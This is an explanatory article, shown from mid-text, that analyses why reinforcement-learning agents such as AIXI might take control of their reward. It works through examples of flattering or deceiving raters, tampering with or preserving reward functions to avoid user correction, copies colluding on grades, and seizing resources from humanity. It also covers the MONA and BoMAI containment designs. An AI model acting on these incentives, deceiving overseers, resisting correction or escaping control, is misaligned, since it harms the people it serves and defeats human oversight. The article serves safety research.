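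Whether the test is worth making depends on the same trade-off as in the safe/try example. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by improving the world. Holding up the card takes one step and, if the distal hypothesis is true, brings no reward during that step. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the card brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. With a probability *q* for the proximal hypothesis, the test pays when the number of steps left is greater than

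$$m=\frac{1.5\,(1-q)}{q}.$$

For a *q* of 0.2, this is 6 steps. If the proximal hypothesis needs a program 10 bits longer than the distal one, the agent needs more than 1,536 steps. Cohen gives an extreme case in which one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares about only five more rewards, so it would have no reason to test them.

People might try to prevent this by holding up cards themselves and telling the agent, by pressing a button in Cohen's example, that these rewards don't count. The proximal hypothesis still fits the evidence if it is changed slightly, so that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Each such exception makes the hypothesis a little more complex and so a little less probable. Cohen would like researchers to examine whether enough exceptions could make the hypothesis too complex for an agent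 to consider at all.

### The six assumptions

Cohen states six assumptions and discusses where most of them might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | A narrow task that a fixed policy can handle |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that somebody has deliberately designed to plan differently |
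| 3. The distal hypothesis isn't vastly more probable at the start | A chess-playing agent |
| 4. Testing the hypotheses costs little | An agent that counts only the next few rewards |
| 5. The agent's possible actions include some way to gain lasting control of its reward | An agent in secure physical isolation |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win | Cohen mentions no exception |

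Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the two hypotheses and concludes that its reward comes from the signal. With the last two added, it then takes control away from people. AIXI satisfies the first two almost by definition, provided that both hypotheses are computable. A long horizon supports the fourth, because most tests then give up little reward compared with what they could gain. Few people would expect to beat AIXI in a contest if it could run at all, which supports the sixth. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the third and fifth assumptions, which concern the agent's prior and its surroundings.

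The chess example shows how the third can fail. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win at chess" can be written as a short program. The rival hypothesis needs a longer one, because it has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and some way to alter the result the computer reports. An agent that plans rationally wouldn't use even one move to test it. But an agent that works in the physical world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so specifying that its reward comes from the camera instead of the box adds little to the model's length.

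The argument also depends on a reasonable prior, since a dogmatic one could make AIXI avoid the camera forever or seize it at the first opportunity.

### From a card to control of the world

Holding up a card brings full reward only until somebody takes the card away. Cohen expects people to object to any visible interference and switch the agent off, so a minor trick would be a poor way to maximise long-term reward. For the same reason, he doubts that the agent would overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward unless it could also stop people from restoring the cell.

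Even after removing the risk from people, the agent could reduce smaller risks, such as a comet strike. Cohen considers an agent that raises its probability of permanent full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If a million steps remain and failure would mean no reward, this adds 0.9 to its expected total reward. The agent has no reason to save energy for other uses, so it would keep using it for protection as long as this increased its expected reward by any amount.

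This is why Cohen and his co-authors claim, in an article for The Decoder, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a competition for resources in which the agent would leave people no energy for growing food.

Cohen says that an agent that accepted the distal hypothesis might also seek power, to make sure the world stayed good. This would be harmless by assumption, because the magic box is always right. If the agent's reward came from a real person's satisfaction instead, it would have a reason not to take over the world, since doing so might dissatisfy that person. An agent that accepted the proximal hypothesis would not have this reason, because it would not need anyone to be satisfied.

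Cohen doesn't think other advanced agents could act as reliable guards, because they would also take control of their rewards if they could. A more capable agent could offer to secure full reward for all of them in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. When his interviewer suggests giving one agent the goal of thwarting another, Cohen replies that the balance would be unstable, because a small lead could give either agent a decisive advantage.

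This part of the argument is more speculative than the two hypotheses. It depends on how hard the world is to control and how people would respond, which AIXI's equation doesn't determine. A weaker agent might also judge that it would lose, and then its best policy is to keep doing the task. Cohen himself doubts that the argument applies to agents that are only somewhat advanced.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

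A designer can remove one of these reasons for interference without shortening the horizon. The agent predicts the future states each plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the method in 2007 for "Gödel machines", agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

If *S* is the state of the world, Θ the settings of the reward function and *k* the current step, a standard agent maximises the expected value of the first sum below, and the new agent maximises the expected value of the second:

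$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The two sums differ only in the subscript of Θ. Changing tomorrow's settings raises the first sum directly, but it affects the second only if it also changes what happens in the world.

It may do so through the agent's own later actions. The agent uses whatever settings it has at each step, so changing them will change what it pursues afterwards. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs by whether the agent accounts for this when it plans.

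In the grid world with two rocks and a diamond, today's settings are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. An agent that predicts its later behaviour scores its options as follows:

| What happens to the settings | What the agent will gather later | Score per step by today's settings |
|---|---|---|
| They stay the same | Both rocks | 2 |
| The user corrects them | The diamond | −1 |
| The agent sets both to +1 | Both rocks and the diamond | 1 |

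The agent no longer gains by setting both values to +1, but it now has a reason to avoid the user and keep its mistaken goal. Under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, the only reason this agent can still have to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

The second design ignores how a change to its settings would affect its later actions. It plans as though it will follow its current settings to the end, so it expects to gather the rocks whatever happens, and all three options score 2. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user or tamper with the settings. In the grid world it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. Its wrong prediction about its own actions makes it easy to correct. The disadvantage is that it also makes no effort to protect its reward function from accidents.

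Everitt and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning algorithms may already resemble one design or the other. Some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions it actually takes, may protect their reward function. Q-learning, which values each action as if the agent will act optimally afterward, even if it won't, may ignore changes to the reward function.

Both designs need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on the function's own future settings. The design that predicts its later behaviour also needs the settings to reveal nothing about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might alter them just to learn from the user's reaction.

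Neither design removes the agent's reason to corrupt the function's input. If today's function counts the diamonds in a camera image, the agent can still score highly by that function if it covers the lens with fake diamonds. Ring and Orseau likewise remark that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box.

For that problem, Everitt and colleagues turn to Bill Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has put fake diamonds on its lens knows that the goal area is empty, so it gains nothing. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent stores 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), and an update to its model reverses the order of the two numbers. A reward function that still reads them in the old order would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

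Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, combining belief-based rewards with the design that ignores changes removes both reasons to tamper. The agent could still exploit a badly written reward function.

AIXI can't adopt this method as it stands, because it receives its reward as a number in the percept and has no reward function to apply to imagined states. A designer would have to supply one, along with some way to find the relevant state, such as the positions of diamonds, in hypotheses that are arbitrary programs.

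Another approach is to treat the user's actions as evidence about an intended reward function that the agent can't change. Such an agent gains nothing from falsifying the evidence, but it may seek more evidence than the user wants to give. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

AIXI pursues reward because its equation selects the actions that maximize expected total reward. A trained AI system has no such equation, and Alex Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that we shouldn't assume it pursues reward. Training adjusts the system towards behaviour that earned reward, but the resulting system may pursue something else or have no concept of reward. A host of Hear This Idea compares this to breeding dogs. If a breeder repeatedly picks the dog from each litter that does best at a task, the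 dogs may become good at the task without ever learning that anyone is selecting them.

Cohen makes two replies. In the first, he considers an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to learn during each game what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what to pursue. The agent can interfere with that observation whether or not people call it "reward". Similarly, a chatbot that learns during a conversation to aim for replies like "perfect, that's great" could try to control what its microphone picks up.

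Cohen also replies that a system is unlikely to become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to. The host offers human evolution as a counterexample. It selected for having descendants, but most people don't make that their goal. Cohen says this is because evolution is slow and learns only from real lives. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test behaviour in imagined situations, so it could, for example, prepare a policy for a world with sperm banks before any existed.

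The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Cohen agrees that training on a narrow task can produce a system whose only goal is to win at chess, which he would describe as a failure of his third assumption. He also accepts that a system that observes no reward after deployment can't test hypotheses about reward, though he expects such systems to be less useful for some tasks. His argument gives the most reason to expect reward-seeking in systems that have to keep learning what to aim for while they work, and much less in systems that have stopped learning.

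### Whether long-horizon learners approach AIXI

The same disagreement arose in 2026, when AIXI Labs announced its founding. The organisation uses variants of AIXI to study the risks of advanced AI, and tries to apply the resulting safety measures to systems based on language models. It expects that reinforcement-learning agents with continual learning and long horizons will approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. If this is right, we can also learn something about those agents from AIXI's reasons for controlling its reward.

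AIXI Labs acknowledges that the claim needs a more rigorous basis. It doesn't know how best to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve, or how limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simple hypotheses. Two further questions are how an ideal predictor should turn the universal prior into proper probabilities and whether better limit-computable predictors exist. One of its researchers takes what the announcement calls a "modest stance", that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of controlling superintelligence. That could be true even if no real system ever came close to AIXI.

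According to a commenter under the announcement, it could mean either that one can in theory define a series of long-horizon learners that approaches AIXI, or that the systems people actually build with popular training methods will approach AIXI. The commenter finds the first claim plausible but sees little reason to believe the second.

The commenter mainly objects that designers use reward to signal the behaviour they want, whereas in AIXI's problem reward is only the quantity to maximise and doesn't have to communicate anything. The commenter therefore isn't surprised that such an agent ends up ignoring what the signal was supposed to mean. On this view, advanced AI has to solve something closer to an assistance game, in which an agent tries to help a person whose wishes it must infer. People know that they perceive the world only through their senses, yet they still learn what others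 want.

The objection could also explain current practice. Developers first train a model to predict a lot of text, then apply reinforcement learning in separate episodes with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes are relatively easy to judge, and the shared text may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. The commenter expects developers to keep these features because they help the reward signal work, and to lengthen the tasks only if the signal still works.

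In a separate exchange under the announcement, AIXI Labs calls language models the best-known approximation of AIXI. It also says it won't advocate reinforcement learning that makes language models more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it.

The objection and the prediction partly concern different systems. AIXI Labs means continual learning over long horizons, while the commenter describes episodic training, which gives the agent less reason to prepare for distant reward. They disagree about what happens as developers extend the tasks. The commenter says the AIXI view would be more convincing if someone described a series of agents, each better than the last at helping people, until one suddenly ignores the signal as AIXI would. The series should begin with episodic training like today's and gradually lengthen the horizon. The comments under the announcement contain no such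 series.

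## Which kinds of manipulation a one-step agent still has reason for

A one-step agent won't give up reward now to gain control of it later, but it still has a reason to manipulate its reward whenever doing so increases its immediate reward. That includes some manipulation that AIXI would reject because it would reduce later reward too much.

### Working, preparing and flattering

A constructed example, with numbers invented for this comparison, shows both effects. At each step, a human rater gives a robot a score between 0 and 1, and this score is the robot's reward. The robot has three options:

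- Work: do the job honestly, for a reward of 0.6 at every step.
- Prepare: spend one step taking control of the reward channel. This pays 0 now, but lets the robot give itself a reward of 1 at every later step.
- Flatter: mislead the rater into giving 0.8 now. The rater then discovers the deception, and the robot gets 0.1 at every later step whatever it does.

With a discount factor of γ, the three options are worth

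$$Q(\text{work})=\frac{0.6}{1-\gamma},\qquad Q(\text{prepare})=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad Q(\text{flatter})=0.8+\frac{0.1\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.9, working is worth 6, preparing 9 and flattering 1.7, so AIXI prepares. The one-step agent compares only the immediate rewards, which are 0.6 for working, 0 for preparing and 0.8 for flattering, so it flatters. It has the same beliefs as AIXI and predicts that its score will collapse, but it counts only the reward that comes before the collapse.

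The three values are easier to compare when multiplied by 1 − γ, which gives 0.6 for working, γ for preparing, and 0.8 − 0.7γ for flattering. Preparing is better than working when γ is above 0.6, which is an effective horizon of only 2.5 steps by Legg and Hutter's formula. Flattering is better than working when γ is below 2/7 (about 0.29). The robot works when γ is between 2/7 and 0.6.

As γ falls from 0.9 to 0, the robot switches from preparing to working and then to flattering, so a shorter horizon doesn't make it steadily more honest. The range of γ in which it works honestly depends on the numbers and can disappear. If the score fell to 0.5 after the flattery instead of 0.1, the robot would flatter at any γ below about 0.62 and prepare at any γ above it.

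### What the short horizon removes

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if an agent values all future rewards, the mere possibility of tampering later gives it a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now.

The one-step agent has no reason to act for the sake of later rewards. It wouldn't give up a reward of 0.6 now to take the reward button at the next step, and it wouldn't behave well today so that people trust it with the button tomorrow. If it already had the button and people were coming to take it away, it wouldn't spend a step barring the door, because pressing the button would give it more reward in that step.

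However, the robot would press the button if somebody left it within reach, since that gives a reward of 1 immediately. It could also gain lasting control without aiming for it. Suppose that taking control requires three actions, and each happens to give an immediate reward of 0.85. The robot takes all three, because each gives more reward than flattering or working. The short horizon removes the reason to give up immediate reward for control, so it offers no protection when the robot can gain control without giving up any.

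*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes two kinds of "reward hacking", getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. A single-step hack is one undesired action that receives a high reward. The paper's example is sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe instead of the truth. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. Flattering is a single-step hack, and preparing is the start of a multi-step one.

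MONA is a training method that rewards an agent only for its current action, with a reward that includes an overseer's opinion of how useful that action will be later. The MONA paper proves that such an agent has an incentive to control its current reward and the overseer's current approval, but no later state or reward, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. The proof follows directly from a causal influence diagram in which no path leads from a later reward to the agent's present objective. The paper also points out that the agent can still gain by making the overseer think that a bad action will turn out well.

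### Manipulation that pays within one step

A one-step agent may still have reason to tamper with its reward function in the way Everitt and colleagues describe, because the change can affect the very next reward.

Suppose the settings in their grid world are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and one diamond lies in the goal area. If the one-step agent is next to the tile that flips the diamond setting, stepping on it raises the next reward from −1 to +1. If the tile is two moves away, the agent has no reason to walk towards it.

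The one-step agent also avoids correction only when it would lower the next reward. With two rocks in the goal area, stepping on the user's tile would change the next reward from 2 to −2, so the agent avoids the user. With an empty goal area, the next reward is 0 whatever the settings are, so the agent has no reason to avoid the correction. AIXI would foresee that the correction would stop it from gaining reward from rocks later.

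An agent that has to learn its reward function from people can also manipulate the learning with a single action. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career goal a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is easier and brings a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother brings 9 more reward than asking the father. The child learns nothing from the answer and has only chosen the easier goal. If each parent were equally likely to give either answer, asking either one would bring an expected reward of 5.5, and the child would have no reason to prefer one parent.

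In another example, a coin toss decides which side a chess-playing agent plays, and the agent normally gets its reward for winning. Before the toss, it can take an action that makes it get the reward for losing instead. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so an agent that counts the result has a reason to take that action, but a one-step agent doesn't, because the game ends many moves later.

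*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay about agents with a discount factor of 0, gives a more realistic example of immediate manipulation. An agent proposes to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. If its supervisor reads the novel before deciding whether to approve it, the propaganda may persuade the supervisor to approve. The designers could hide the text, but then the supervisor would be worse at judging its effect on other readers. The essay calls separating approval from the action in this way "decoupling", and notes that it can never be complete, because any information about an action influences the person who receives it.

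Punishment can deter a one-step agent only if it arrives in the same step as the action. Suppose the rater sometimes notices the robot's flattery immediately and gives 0 instead of 0.8. The robot works if the rater catches more than a quarter of its attempts this way. If the rater catches every attempt but only one step later, the robot still flatters. AIXI's choice depends mainly on later rewards. At γ = 0.9, it would prefer working whenever flattery reduced its later reward below about 0.58 per step.

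### When an agent doubts that it would use its control

A one-step planner such as Self-AIXI counts distant reward, so it has the same reason as AIXI to prepare to manipulate its reward. However, it predicts its own later actions, and it may not expect to use the control it gains.

Suppose control gives a reward of 1 at each step when the robot uses it and 0 at each step when it doesn't. If the planner gives a probability of *p* to using its control at each later step, preparing is worth 9*p* at γ = 0.9. Working is worth 6, so the planner prepares when *p* is above 2/3. For other discount factors, *p* has to be above 0.6/γ, which is more than 0.6 even when γ is close to 1.

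| Agent | Work | Prepare | Flatter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, γ = 0.9 | 6 | 9 | 1.7 | Prepare |
| One-step planner, γ = 0.9, *p* = 0.9 | 6 | 8.1 | 1.7 | Prepare |
| One-step planner, γ = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.7 | Work |
| AIXI, γ = 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 | Work |
| One-step agent, γ = 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | Flatter |

The planner with a *p* of 0.5 works honestly only because it underestimates how likely it is to use control if it gains it. If it ever gained control by accident, it would use it, because doing so would give an immediate reward of 1 rather than 0. Its self-model would then learn to predict this, *p* would rise above 2/3, and the planner would prepare the next time it had the choice. Its underestimate is the same kind of mistake as in the sink or swim example, except that here it keeps people safe. Random exploration, which Kim and Lee use to repair the optimality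 proof, would eventually remove that protection.

### How much fits into one step

So far, each option has taken exactly one step. In practice, one action might be a keystroke, a long text or a program that keeps running, and the one-step agent's behaviour depends on which it is.

Suppose a step lasts several hours, and one action is a schedule for all of them. The reward for the step is the sum of the hourly rewards. Working gives a reward of 0.6 per hour. Taking control requires one hour without reward, after which the robot gets 1 per hour. Flattery gives 0.8 for one hour but ruins the score afterwards, so the best time for it is the last hour of the step.

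| Hours in one step | Work throughout | Work, then flatter in the last hour | Take control, then use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7 |

With steps of one or two hours, the one-step agent flatters at the end of each step. With steps of four hours or more, it takes control, as AIXI does. Working throughout is never the one-step agent's best schedule, because the loss from flattering in a step's last hour always comes after that step ends. An AIXI with a fixed lifetime also flatters in its last step if it has not gained control by then, because at that point it is a one-step agent.

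The step length at which the agent takes control also depends on how the designers calculate a step's reward. If the reward is only the last hour's reading instead of the total, taking control in a two-hour step earns 1 and flattering in the last hour earns 0.8, so the agent takes control at half the step length it would otherwise need.

An agent that plans over several short steps can act differently from one that plans over a single long step. An agent with one-hour steps that always counts the next two rewards plans to work now and flatter in the next hour, for a total of 1.4. An hour later, its horizon has moved forward and it makes the same plan again, so it keeps working and never flatters. Farquhar and colleagues consider horizons of several steps as a compromise between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, but warn that their effects are hard to predict, because each action depends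 on later actions with their own horizons. They expect longer horizons to produce more capable agents with more opportunity for multi-step hacks.

The length of a step hardly matters to an agent that counts the whole future. Everitt and colleagues say that dividing time into fine enough steps should make little difference to their analysis. In the robot's case, the designers could split each step in two, give each part half the reward, and replace γ by its square root. Preparing would still be worth 1.5 times as much as working. For the one-step agent, the same change halves the time a scheme has to produce reward.

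Very short steps can make the agent useless. If each action is a keystroke and the rater scores only finished messages, only the last keystroke can bring reward, so the agent has no reason to start typing any message, whether flattering or honest.

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. By this definition, a long text is a single step if the agent receives neither while writing it. The text may still contain an elaborate scheme, such as an opening that wins the reader's trust and an ending that exploits it. A horizon of one doesn't discourage this, because the whole scheme is contained in one action.

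They advise designers to make each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable damage by itself. A turn of dialogue or a single request to a web server is a natural step for many systems. They admit that for an agent far more capable than people, the safe size might be very small, and nobody knows how small.

A one-step agent may also start a program that raises the current score by flooding the rater with favourable reports. The program's effects after the step ends give the agent no reason to start it, but the program keeps running anyway. Stopping it at the next step would take an action, which the agent would choose only if it scored better at that step than the alternatives.

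### A button that costs the next step

*Open Problems with Myopia* tests whether a discount factor of 0 makes an agent ignore the future. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next one. The essay uses "episode" to mean a single decision, which is one step for the one-step agent.

The essay treats leaving the button alone as a simple model of deception, because a deceptive AI would also give up reward now to get more later. For example, it might behave well during training so that people deploy it. Designers who want a reliably myopic agent should therefore hope that it presses the button.

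Pressing the button changes the total discounted reward by 1 − 10γ, so an agent that counts the whole future doesn't press it if γ is above 0.1. At γ = 0.9, each press lowers AIXI's total discounted reward by 8. The one-step agent counts only the +1 and presses every time. It gets +1 in the first step and −9 in every later one, so after 100 steps its undiscounted total is −890, compared with 0 for an agent that never pressed.

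The current reward depends on what the agent does now and what it did in the previous step:

| | Pressed in the previous step | Didn't press in the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Press now | −9 | +1 |
| Don't press now | −10 | 0 |

The essay argues that even agents with a discount factor of 0 might leave the button alone, because they could in effect trade with each other across time. Each would agree not to press if the agent before it hadn't pressed. They don't have to communicate, because agents that reason alike can expect to reach the same decision. A typical agent gets −9 if all of them press and 0 if none does, so not pressing seems to gain an agent 9 in the current step, even if it gives no weight to the future. The essay calls this reasoning "superrationality".

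### Why the one-step agent doesn't make the trade

The argument compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. The one-step agent can't choose between those two cells, because its history contains its previous action and so it already knows which column it is in when it decides. Pressing adds 1 in either column.

If we erased the previous action from the agent's memory, along with everything that would reveal it, the agent could be uncertain about the column. It would still make the trade only if it treated its present choice as evidence about its past one. If deciding to press raised the probability that it had pressed before by more than 10 percentage points, the expected loss would exceed the gain of 1.

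*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes the two ways to handle such evidence. An agent using evidential decision theory updates its beliefs about hidden facts on the action it is considering, while one using causal decision theory doesn't if the action has no effect on those facts. If *a* is the action and *s* is the hidden fact of whether the agent pressed before, the evidential agent weighs the possibilities by P(*s* | *a*) and the causal agent by P(*s*).

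The one-step agent uses AIXI's mixture, which weights hypotheses by the history and not by the action the agent is about to take. The agent treats the action as an input to the environment, so considering whether to press the button gives it no evidence about its past. It would press the button even without its memory, if its hypotheses correctly describe what the button does.

That condition matters because an agent can stay wrong about an action it never takes. If it had never pressed and wrongly expected an immediate loss from pressing, it would appear to be trading with its future self when it was only mistaken.

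Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test with the same structure and hid the previous action from the learner. In some runs, a learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0 kept giving up immediate reward because it treated the correlation between its successive actions as an effect of the current action.

The trade would appeal to other kinds of agents. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies decision theories as evidential or causal, and as updateful or updateless. An updateful agent chooses in light of what it has observed, while an updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. An updateless agent might not press the button even if it remembers its last action, because a policy of never pressing gives 0 on a typical step instead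 of −9. An evidential agent that updates on its full history would press, because it already remembers what its choice might have been evidence of. The one-step agent is updateful and, in this problem, acts like a causal agent.

*Open Problems with Myopia* asks for a "dumb decision theory" that refuses such trades and never turns itself into an agent that accepts them. It suggests that causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but not the last. A causal agent that expects to face many such problems has a reason to rewrite itself, because doing so would get it more reward later. This reason doesn't apply to a causal agent with a horizon of one. Such an agent seems to meet the last requirement better than one that only follows causal decision theory, unless rewriting itself increases its reward within that step.

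A commenter on the essay objects to the word "dumb". An agent that refuses to trade could regard agents that trade as giving up reward for nothing. In the button case, though, refusing loses the agent 9 reward per step.

### Uncertainty about when and where the agent is

The essay's second argument doesn't depend on trade. Suppose pressing gives +1 now and −10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is in might be one of those agents. If it thinks the chance of that is above 10%, it expects to lose by pressing, even if it cares only about the present.

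The one-step agent can tell which step it is in by counting the entries in its history. It presses up to step 1,000. After that, it stops pressing if its own press would lower its current reward, which is ordinary short-sighted behaviour.

However, the agent's history doesn't tell it what lies outside its own percepts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in February 2026 that reward-seeking agents may respond to distant parties as well as to their developers. For example, a hostile country could promise to reward or simulate an AI later, depending on whether it helps now. The developers could also promise to use a future superintelligence to judge the AI's past actions. Redwood Research thinks such influence is worryingly likely to work and that the available countermeasures are somewhat unreliable.

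A promise of later reward gives the one-step agent no reason to help a distant party. A simulation can, because the agent might already be in it and would then receive the reward for helping in the current step. Suppose the robot assigns probability *q* to being in a simulation that gives a reward of 1 for helping and 0 for anything else, while outside the simulation flattering gives 0.8 and helping gives 0. Helping is better when *q* > 0.8(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above about 44%. The robot's reward can't exceed 1, so the distant party can't make up for a low probability by promising more. AIXI could be easier to influence, since a simulation that continued for many steps could give it a much larger total reward.

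### Copies that act at the same time

Trades across time fail because the agent already knows its past action. This doesn't apply when several copies of the agent act in the same step, since none has seen what the others are doing.

Suppose two copies grade each other's work. An honest grade is worth 0.6 to the copy that receives it, and an inflated one is worth 1. Inflating a grade takes extra effort, which lowers the grader's payoff by 0.1. Each copy therefore gets 0.6 if both grade honestly and 0.9 if both inflate. But whatever the other does, each copy gets 0.1 more by grading honestly.

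The one-step agent, which treats its action as separate from the rest of the world, grades honestly. A one-step agent that predicted its actions and percepts together, like the embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues study, could take its own inflated grade as evidence that its copy is inflating too. It would inflate if doing so raised its estimated probability of receiving an inflated grade by more than 25 percentage points. A horizon of one doesn't prevent this collusion, because the collusion increases reward within the same step.

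Meulemans and colleagues expect such similarities to be common, because developers often run many instances of the same base model and agents trained separately on similar tasks may develop similar strategies. They also prove that a simplicity prior over whole universes, agent included, always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe of similar agents takes a shorter program to describe. The one-step agent avoids this collusion because it shares AIXI's assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. A designer who gave it a more realistic view of itself would remove that protection, even if it still planned only one step ahead.

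## Confining the agent's interest to one episode: the BoMAI design

A long step gives a one-step agent time to take control of its reward before the step ends, while a very short step can make it useless. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose a design to avoid this trade-off in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), plans over an episode of many steps but counts only the reward in that episode. It runs in a sealed room, so nothing it causes outside can affect its reward before the episode ends.

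BoMAI resembles an AIXI with a fixed lifetime that begins a new life after every episode but keeps what it has learned. The last step whose reward counts is fixed during an episode, so BoMAI can't keep postponing its reward the way an agent with a sliding horizon can.

### The room and the door

At each step, BoMAI displays text on a screen for a human operator, who types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The operator and the computer are in a room with one door. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and begins it.

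The design needs both the short horizon and the room, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. The agent could spend three steps without reward getting somebody outside to take over the reward channel, then receive 1 for each of the remaining seven steps, or 7 in total.

If the computer has an internet connection, this scheme yields a reward of 7 within the episode, so even an agent that ignores later episodes prefers it. In the sealed room, nobody outside can act on the agent's messages until the door opens, and by then the episode is over. The scheme therefore yields nothing in the current episode, so BoMAI does the work.

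The room alone wouldn't stop an agent that counts all future reward. It could spend the whole episode persuading the operator to help it after the operator leaves. The agent gives up a reward of 6 in this episode, but if it succeeds, it gets 10 instead of 6 in every later one. Its total reward is then higher if at least two more episodes follow.

A human operator gives the reward because some tasks, such as proposing a research agenda, are hard to grade automatically. Cohen and colleagues say the operator isn't a safety measure.

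In Cohen and colleagues' design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage to block electromagnetic signals. The computer is out of reach in the inner concrete wall, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining. They also check whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but a person stops only about one every few years. Vibrations through the solid supports are a more serious problem. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build the room.

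### How BoMAI learns and plans

BoMAI has a list of world-models, which are its hypotheses about the environment, and updates their weights in the same way as AIXI. AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, however, while BoMAI picks the single most probable model at the start of each episode and plans with that one alone. If $\hat\nu$ is the chosen model and *m* the number of steps in an episode, BoMAI follows the policy π that maximises

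$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_j\Big],$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at step *j* of the current episode. There is no term for later episodes.

In some episodes, BoMAI doesn't choose its own actions. A human mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses them instead. BoMAI also has a list of policies that the mentor might be following, and it learns from what the mentor does. The probability that the mentor leads the next episode is

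$$p=\min\{1,\ \eta\times\text{expected information gain}\}.$$

The information gain measures how much a mentor-led episode would change BoMAI's beliefs about the world and about the mentor. The designers choose the constant η. If η = 2 and the expected gain is 0.1, the mentor leads the episode with a probability of 2 × 0.1 = 20%.

The forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Michael Cohen, 2019) explains why BoMAI uses a mentor. An agent that explores thoroughly by itself would have to try killing everyone, just to check that this wasn't "a weird cheat code". The mentor tries only things that a person would try, so exploration is about as safe as the mentor. But BoMAI isn't guaranteed to find a strategy that it could discover only by doing something no mentor would do.

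### Why its reward reaches human level

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, to within any margin. They assume that BoMAI's world-models include the true environment, that its candidate policies include the mentor's policy, and that its prior has finite entropy. The world-models include every environment that a program with access to random bits can simulate, so the first assumption amounts to the world being computable in this sense.

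The proof begins with the mentor. A mentor-led episode has a probability of *p* and an expected information gain of at least *p*/η, so each episode brings an expected gain of at least *p*²/η. BoMAI starts with only a finite amount to learn, so these gains can't add up to infinity. In the true environment, the expected sum of *p*² over all episodes is at most

$$\frac{\eta\times\text{entropy of the prior}}{w(\text{mentor's policy})\times w(\text{true environment})},$$

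where *w* is the prior weight. The mentor's role therefore shrinks towards nothing, although it may never quite end. For example, if *p* were 1 in the first episode, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, the sum of *p*² would stay below 1.65. The mentor would lead about 14 of the first million episodes, but the expected number would keep growing forever.

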